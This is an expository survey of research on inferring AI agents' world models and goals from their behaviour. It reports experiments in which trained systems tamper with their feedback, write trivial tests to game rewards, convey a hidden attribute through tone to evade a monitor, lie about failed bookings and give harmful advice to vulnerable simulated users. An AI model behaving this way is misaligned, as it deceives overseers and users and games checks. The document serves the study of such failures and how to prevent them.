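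Records from additional environments can narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour cannot rule out any choice. If the AI instead moves to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, observers can establish that it will not consider treatment 1 more than 55 points worse, but both choices remain possible. The range also widens if the AI's model is slightly inaccurate. When Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the range for the patients on the second drug grew to between 55 points worse and 88 points better.

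Some of the AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from any record of its behaviour. One example is its belief about whether a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with a belief in perfect equality on this measure and with a belief in substantial inequality.

### Agents with many goals

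A tester can keep the environment fixed and give the agent many different goals. Richens and colleagues (2025) do this for general agents, using goals of up to n steps in sequence. The tester offers a choice between two goals, and the agent's first action reveals which one it considers more achievable.

An invented example illustrates a version of the method in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 62% of the time. The tester asks the robot to choose between opening the door exactly five times in nine attempts and exactly six times, and it chooses six. Given a choice between exactly six and exactly seven, it chooses six again. Six successes are more likely than five only if each push works more than 60% of the time, and more likely than seven only if it works less than 70% of the time. The robot's choices therefore imply that the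 probability is between 60% and 70%. With 99 attempts, the same method would narrow the range to one percentage point.

Richens and colleagues show that even an agent that often fails must reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. By their bound, a perfect agent's choices among goals of up to 51 steps determine a probability of one half to within 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the bound gives the same accuracy with goals of up to 501 steps. But even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only goals for the next step.

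They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theoretical guarantee put no useful limit on the error in the recovered model. But the average error was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theory predicts for more reliable agents.

The recovered model shows how each state and action lead to the next state. It does not generally show the direction of causation between variables that change in the same step. If a user's mood and opinion always changed together, for example, the model could not show which influenced the other. An agent can therefore pursue new goals with less causal knowledge than it needs to adapt to new environments. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the entire state of the environment, whereas Richens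 and Everitt allow hidden variables.

Lu and colleagues object that no imperfect agent is reliable across all goals. They prove that if such an agent chooses by a fixed rule based on its current state and goal, its success rate relative to the best possible will fall below any given level on some long enough goal. They instead check the agent's competence separately for each *transition*, the step from one state to another after a particular action. For goals of 100 steps, this guaranteed an error of at most about 0.7 percentage points on the transitions that passed, compared with 5.3 under Richens and colleagues' bound.

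One experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. An agent that planned with its own incomplete model of the maze consistently found the key and unlocked the door. When it had to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

The check requires the tester to know the true probability of each transition, for example from a simulator or a reliable log. It can show where an agent's implied model is accurate, but it can't supply a missing part of someone's diagram. Assuming that an agent is competent can also be misleading when it performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same poor behaviour would count as good, so a tester looking for a model that explains the agent's choices might recover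 the false one.

### Asking an agent enough questions

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes the tester knows the agent's exact policy under as many changes as the tester likes. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks how many experiments it would take to recover the causal structure if each one showed only a single action sampled from the policy, and how that number would depend on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams.

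In the matching example, Richens and Everitt's procedure picks values of q at random and counts how often the agent makes each choice. Even if every choice were optimal, the estimate of 0.7 would typically be off by about 0.04 after 100 choices and about 0.004 after 10,000. A tester who trusted every answer could instead halve the range of possible values with each question, and in ten questions would find the value of q at which the agent's choice flips to within 0.001. But an agent that is nearly indifferent between the options may choose at random, and one misleading answer would send this search into the wrong half of the range. Asking more questions also can't remove the error due to regret. An agent with a regret of 0.05 might always flip at 0.75 instead of 5/7, and the tester would then infer 0.67 however many times they asked.

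The questions are also unusual because the tester tells the agent exactly what has changed. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents must detect changes through their senses, which are part of the environment. One of the theorem's authors agreed in a comment that announcing the change is unnatural, but replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder. An agent that can cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so the theorem applies to it too.

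The reply is sound for agents that do cope, but the available evidence may not be enough to identify a change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads 75% of the time. Someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. The results are the same for this coin, but with a coin that always landed tails, the first method would produce heads half the time and the second every time.

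The forum post suggests putting such questions to a language model, for example by telling it that a person's dietary habits have changed and inferring what consequences it predicts. This is far easier than changing anyone's diet, but it makes the model's regret hard to check, because the tester would have to make each change for real and find the best policy under it. A tester who could do that could usually test the arrows directly by measuring how the other variables responded. The agent's choices are therefore most useful when the tester can only describe a change, but then the tester usually has to assume that the agent is competent.

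### Whose model is it?

The procedure returns the causal model that competent choices imply, but the agent need not contain that model. In the matching example, the agent could be a table with two entries, one for a flip at 5/7 and one for a flip at 5/9. The tester could calculate the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 from its choices, although the table contains neither number and nothing in it represents an influence of X on Y. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and Levine notes that the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents that model. The forum post calls the term "world model" misleading for this reason. It also points out that the tester chooses the variables, so the same person or language model would yield one causal model for sodium intake and blood pressure and another for dietary habits and life expectancy.

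If the agent is not competent, the recovered model may not match the environment either. Suppose the agent in the matching example flips at q = 0.8 when X is 0. The tester would infer a probability of 0.625, although the true value is 0.7. The agent might be acting sensibly on a false belief, or it might have the right probability and use it badly. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, their procedure recovers the agent's model. The tester then learns about the agent's beliefs but has no guarantee that they match the world.

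*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) treats an agent's causal beliefs as a separate subject of study when the agent is suboptimal or when parts of the environment matter little to its task. Testers might want to know, for example, which parts of its environment the agent considers safe to manipulate.

Both interpretations depend on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If the tester in the matching example wrongly thought a match at 1 was worth twice as much as a match at 0, they would infer a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.7 from the flip at 5/7.

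## Can tests show what the agent is trying to achieve?

Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices requires knowing the agent's utility function. Engineers can usually find the reward used in training in the code that computes it. But a utility node in a diagram of the trained system represents a quantity that the system chooses its actions to increase, which may not be the training reward. A recommender trained on clicks might be pursuing clicks, pursuing something that correlated with clicks during training, or following habits that serve no single goal.

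### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems whose main goal is reward. In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish rather than decisions made for the sake of the button. The robot may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying up.

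Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice, because a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the system never tries a way of getting reward, the algorithm can't reinforce it.

Turner later limited the essay's argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. That is now the most important case, and the argument is weaker there. A language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

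### What strong optimisation selects

Incentive analysis can withstand much of this objection. Training favours behaviour that earns reward, so if stirring users up earns more clicks and the recommender tries it, training will tend to produce a recommender that stirs users up, whatever it is pursuing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in December 2025, applies this reasoning to several rival theories. Some people expect powerful AI systems to seek reward, others expect a mixture of context-dependent habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can point out that the system it predicts would do well in training. In the essay, "motivation" means a model that helps predict a system's decisions, not a mechanism inside it.

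Composer's invalid tool calls show the limits of this reply. The reward explains why training selected these calls, but the model would have made them whether it was trying to get reward or had only learned a habit.

Turner answers the selection argument by saying that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. So even where the reward predicts behaviour, it does not show which of the accompanying goals the system has. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated them.

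### Correct code or approved code

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines this problem formally. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution that occurs in training.

In the paper's example, developers train a system to assess whether code is correct, and an engineer correctly labels every training example. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. A causal influence diagram represents the first goal with an arrow from the code's correctness to the utility, and the second with an arrow from the engineer's verdict to the utility. The system gets full reward in training with either goal because the verdict always matches the truth.

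Suppose the system then checks 100 new programs, 30 of which contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. A capable system with the first goal labels all 100 accurately. One with the second goal passes the 30 faulty programs, because the engineer would have. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an *evaluation simulator*.

Predictable mistakes during training make matters worse. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of timing bug, a system earns more reward by passing code with that bug than by reporting it. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator, if its answers affect nothing else that matters to the reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

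### The impossibility theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, which would report its own best guess.

The proof uses a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict in every situation. Its answers in training are all true, so it performs optimally there and the method may produce it. Outside training, it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. A more general lemma extends the argument beyond honesty to any two utility functions that are indistinguishable in training but favour very different actions elsewhere.

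"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of these systems. The theorem relies heavily on this assumption, and it does not establish how likely an evaluation simulator is. It would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest systems, perhaps because honesty was easier to learn. But the developers would need evidence that their method did this, and correct answers in training can't provide it.

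Adding harder programs to the training data does not solve the problem by itself, because someone has to label them. If the engineer labels them wrongly, the reward favours the evaluation simulator. A team with better tools might label them correctly, but the system could then learn to predict the team's labels.

The theorem does not rule out evidence from inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. Researchers might find, for example, that a code checker represents which bugs the engineer would notice. They could then swap that activity between two runs to see whether swapping it changes the answers. But if developers rewarded the system based on the method's findings, the method would become part of the evaluator, and it too could be right in training and wrong elsewhere.

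### Scoring a utility by how well it predicts choices

A proposed utility can also receive a score instead of a simple yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), takes four steps:

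1. Choose a decision and a utility function that the system might be optimising.
2. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies describe agents of varying competence that pursue this utility and have no other tendencies.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

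For a single decision, the policies in the second step choose option d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β E[U | d, s]). The number β represents how consistently the agent chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. With n options, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

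Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly.

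The score is 0 for any utility that the system can't affect, including one that is the same whatever happens. Every policy is optimal for such a utility, so it is consistent with any behaviour and can't be used to predict what the system will do.

If analysts don't know the agent's utility function, they can search a class of candidates for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in some unknown way.

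Their experiments show that the search can favour the wrong utility. In a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, they computed optimal policies for reaching a goal region between one and four squares long. They then scored each policy against its actual reward, and against utilities that a neural network found by searching:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Average score from the search |
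|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal region is larger, the policy still heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's route better than the actual reward does, because other routes would also earn the actual reward. Someone who labelled the utility node with the highest-scoring utility function would leave out goal squares that the policy was designed to value.

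The score can also be higher for a means than for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some other variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. If posts affected clicks only by changing opinions, a recommender trying to get clicks would score at least as high for opinions as for clicks. The earlier test for terminal edges could distinguish the two goals by removing opinions' effect on clicks during training.

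### Criticisms of the yes-or-no test

Two of the paper's authors had worked on "Discovering Agents", which contains that test. Like Carey, MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to decide beforehand which variables are mechanisms. They draw the same mouse with and without mechanism nodes, and the earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that includes them. They also object that the algorithm requires the agent's utility to be a variable in the model, whereas MEG adds the utility as a hypothesis. The earlier method gives only a yes or a no, and they describe it as theoretical, whereas they have run MEG on a computer.

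"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that the earlier method has an advantage over MEG because it changes the environment. MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it is measured, so it may attribute a goal to a system that doesn't predict the system's choices under other conditions. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. Measuring MEG under interventions might help, but the paper leaves this to future work.

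The choice of variables remains a problem for both methods. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is flexible enough. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little about its goals. A low score can also mean that the analyst failed to measure the variables that the system's goal depends on.

### Language models that stop measuring too soon

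A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

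One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and a model can measure them as often as it likes, with errors of around 10%. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures accurately enough, when measuring is its only task, to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

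The other three tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In one, the model only has to state the best division. In another, it has to build the towers while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts it. The last task combines this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

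Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then carried on after measuring each once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when instructed to "really go for it", but still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

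These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The study also tested only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A model could therefore score low because it was strongly pursuing a different goal.

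### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for such a goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in all 100 runs. It would behave this way whether its only goal was to reach the square or it also had the goal of collecting keys.

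The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

A utility function that rewards reaching the goal, with a bonus for keys, would fit these results better than one that rewards only the goal. But the model usually ignored the key when fetching it meant a detour, so the bonus would have to be small or appear only sometimes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. In that case, the key would distract the model without being something it was trying to get.

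To look for signs of the model's beliefs, they also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes could therefore come from a false picture of the grid, although some would be right in the reconstructed grid by chance, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The study does not establish that the model acts on this picture. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in every layer at once.

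### Separating two goals, and the third that remains

To separate two candidate utilities, testers need an environment in which they favour different actions. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser supplies one, because such an agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Other pairs need other environments:

| Candidate utilities | Environment that separates them | Another utility that could pass for the first |
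|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, or the engineer's verdict | Programs with planted bugs that the engineer would miss | The testers' verdict |
| Rubbish in the bin, or presses of the button | A choice between rubbish in the bin with no press and a press with no rubbish in the bin | Rubbish out of sight |
| Clicks, or strong opinions | Simulated users who click more when they are calm | Time spent on the site |
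| Total reward for a task, or reward for each action | A step that loses reward now but gains more later | Completing the task |

The last pair comes from work on systems that seek some form of success in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a system might pursue strong reinforcement of each action instead of high reward over a whole episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make similar goals plausible. A test that rules out one of these goals may not rule out the others.

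More tests can rule out more candidates, but only among those someone has thought of. If a tester lists eight utilities and each test eliminates half of those remaining, three tests leave one. A utility missing from the list may still fit every result. For example, a code checker might report the truth about programs of up to 10,000 lines and the engineer's likely verdict on longer ones. If the testers used only the shorter programs, it would pass every test. The lemma behind the impossibility theorem applies to tests as well as training, since each test only adds one more situation in which the remaining utilities must agree.

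Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always maximises its utility, sees its whole environment and generalises perfectly, and that the tester can design new environments for it. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. They also warn that a system with a different goal may behave as its testers want when that is useful to it. For example, a robot that wanted its trainers to keep using it could pass the button test by putting the rubbish in the bin.

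An analyst may not need to settle on a single utility. A recommender that pursues clicks and one that pursues time on the site could both gain from changing users' opinions, so the analyst would warn of the same incentive in either case. To conclude that the recommender has no such incentive, the analyst would have to rule out every plausible utility that opinions affect.

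## What have experiments on trained AI systems found?

Researchers can test a claim about incentives without determining what a trained system is trying to achieve. They train one system whose actions can affect its reward through a certain path and another whose actions cannot affect it through that path, then compare what the two learn to do. Such experiments date back to at least 2020. Systems have usually learned the predicted behaviour when the path was present, but when they have not, the reason has often been unclear.

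### Learners that shape their own future inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it.

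The researchers built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next, so an agent that always cooperates does better than one that always defects. But the researchers trained the agent to maximise only its present reward. A diagram of that objective has no path from the agent's move through the next round to its utility, so the agent should learn to defect.

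With a basic learning algorithm, the agent learned to defect. It often learned to cooperate, however, when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that have been cooperating tend to score higher when they are compared, so the copying favours cooperation even though each agent's own training favours defecting. The reward was the same in both conditions. A diagram of one agent and its reward leaves out the copying and therefore the extra causal path it creates.

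Even without copying, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection.

The other unit test had the same pattern of results. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round, so it lowers total error in the long run only if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25. Basic learners predicted 0, while learners trained with population-based training often predicted more than 0.5.

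Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the basic learner's level in most of the unit tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The fix failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. Success in the unit tests was therefore poor evidence that the fix would work in a more complicated environment.

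### Separating the feedback from the action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a redesign meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. Their agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Its feedback was a score encoded in the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

In the redesign, a supervisor scores how good an action would be in the long run, and the agent maximises only the score for the current step. The agent also draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for feedback on the other, k. If a disturbs the blocks, the false score is applied to k, which did not cause the tampering.

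The proof for one version is short. Let δ be the true approval of k, and let c be the amount that tampering adds to it. The algorithm adjusts the policy π in proportion to the feedback multiplied by ∇log π(k), whose average is zero. Because a and k are independent in any given state,

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

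Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about, so it would not cover an action that raises only its own score. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

| Training design | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
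| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain. Without this baseline, a reader might mistake the 6% in the row above for evidence of a remaining incentive. The agents that received approval for the action they took also behaved as a diagram of their objective would suggest. Throwing the blocks raised their score immediately, and they did it when their route to the apples passed close by, but they did not seek out opportunities to tamper.

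Training can undermine a measurement, as happened with the tampering detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The Q-learning version supports the same lesson as population-based training. It needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and without that correction tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that feedback alone is not enough to work out what an algorithm optimises. An analyst who draws a diagram from the reward code could therefore miss an incentive that the learning algorithm creates. The experiment used only two training runs per design, but tampering rates differed by less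 than three percentage points between the two runs of every design except ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Removing a path and putting it back

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used causal influence diagrams to design a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), then tested it on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with the immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. A MONA agent could still gain from misleading the overseer about that step.

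In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow indicated it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

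The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. To find out why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but had no effect on the MONA model's. In one example, the ordinary model described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, then based its decision on that tone.

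The researchers then changed the source of the approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and using the result to score the rewriting. This restored a path from the rewriting, through the decision, to the reward. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone. It was still optimising only one step ahead, so training with a short horizon could find this trick. The result is strong evidence for the diagram's explanation, because the behaviour disappeared when the path was removed and returned when it was restored.

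In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor had probably not taught it to hide the information.

In a programming task, the model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that only lists the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model could still cheat over multiple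 steps for some other reason, even if training gives it no incentive to do so.

### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the path from a chatbot's answers, through the user's reaction, to the chatbot's reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, using approval from simulated users as the reward. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed.

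In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful advice, so the other 98% served as a comparison group within the same training run. The model learned to recognise the 2% and give them harmful advice, while it continued to advise the others appropriately. The researchers also wrote two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. The trained model gave harmful advice in only one of them, so it was responding to signs of vulnerability, which a diagram can represent as a response incentive.

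Blocking one way of getting approval sometimes led the chatbot to find another. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all. A diagram with a single arrow from "lies" to "approval" would have suggested that the filter was enough. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety benchmarks.

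The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. The experiment shows that a system can learn through training to find and use a path from manipulation to reward, but it does not measure how many real users would reward manipulation.

### When the behaviour fails to appear

A redesigned system may stop misbehaving because it no longer has an incentive to, or because it has not learned to do much. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives an example from a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice.

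| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval learned from examples | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from the original team's released data. With perfect approval, the agent could clearly push boxes and still did not cheat. With learned approval, it failed at the task in most episodes, so it had little chance of scoring twice. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and says that longer training might produce either good behaviour or more cheating.

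Williams and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they trained their chatbot to look up to ten steps ahead. A longer horizon gives a chatbot more ways to benefit from influencing users, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They concluded that their training method was too unstable at that length to optimise well. In the simulated news recommender, too, population-based training caused more drift than basic training only among systems that were more than about 60% accurate. Anyone testing only weaker systems would have wrongly concluded that the copying was harmless.

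The loan experiment suggests how to make a negative result more informative. Researchers can restore the path and check that the same learner then finds the behaviour with the same amount of training. They can also check whether the system ever tried the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues found that both their ordinary and MONA models tried multi-step cheating during training, but only the ordinary models learned to rely on it.

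### Does written reasoning cause the answer?

The experiments above change how a system learns. With a language model that is already trained, researchers can instead edit the text it works from. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which suggests the diagram instruction → reasoning → answer. If this diagram is right, reading the reasoning should help an overseer understand why the model gave its answer. But the model also has access to the instruction when it answers, so the instruction could determine the answer directly, without the written reasoning affecting it.

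Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested each arrow into the answer. They changed the reasoning while keeping the instruction fixed, and changed the instruction while keeping the reasoning fixed. For GPT-3.5, two kinds of problem gave opposite results:

| Condition | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.2% | 74.2% |
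| Numbers in the reasoning replaced at random | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Reasoning replaced with correct reasoning | 76.8% | 100% |
| Wrong answer suggested in the instruction | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On the school problems, the model's answer followed its reasoning and was not affected by the suggestion. On the addition problems, the answer depended little on the model's working, and the suggestion often led to a wrong answer even though the working was unchanged.

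Of the 24 combinations of four models and six tasks, only 4 fitted the simple chain. In 5, the instruction affected the answer but the reasoning did not. In 10, both did, and in the other 5, neither had a detectable effect. The experiments never varied the question, so the last result does not mean that the answer was independent of it.

These diagrams include an arrow only when an effect is statistically significant, which makes their missing arrows unreliable. Suggesting a wrong answer to GPT-3.5 reduced its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on a set of 600 logic questions and by 2.5 points on another set with only 204 questions. Only the first reduction was significant, so only the diagram for the first set has an arrow from instruction to answer, although the measured effect was larger on the second.

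*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to reasoning models, which think at length before writing out the steps of a solution. The chain fitted 63% of model-task combinations for reasoning models, compared with 30% for ordinary models. It fitted 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and 50% for smaller models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output.

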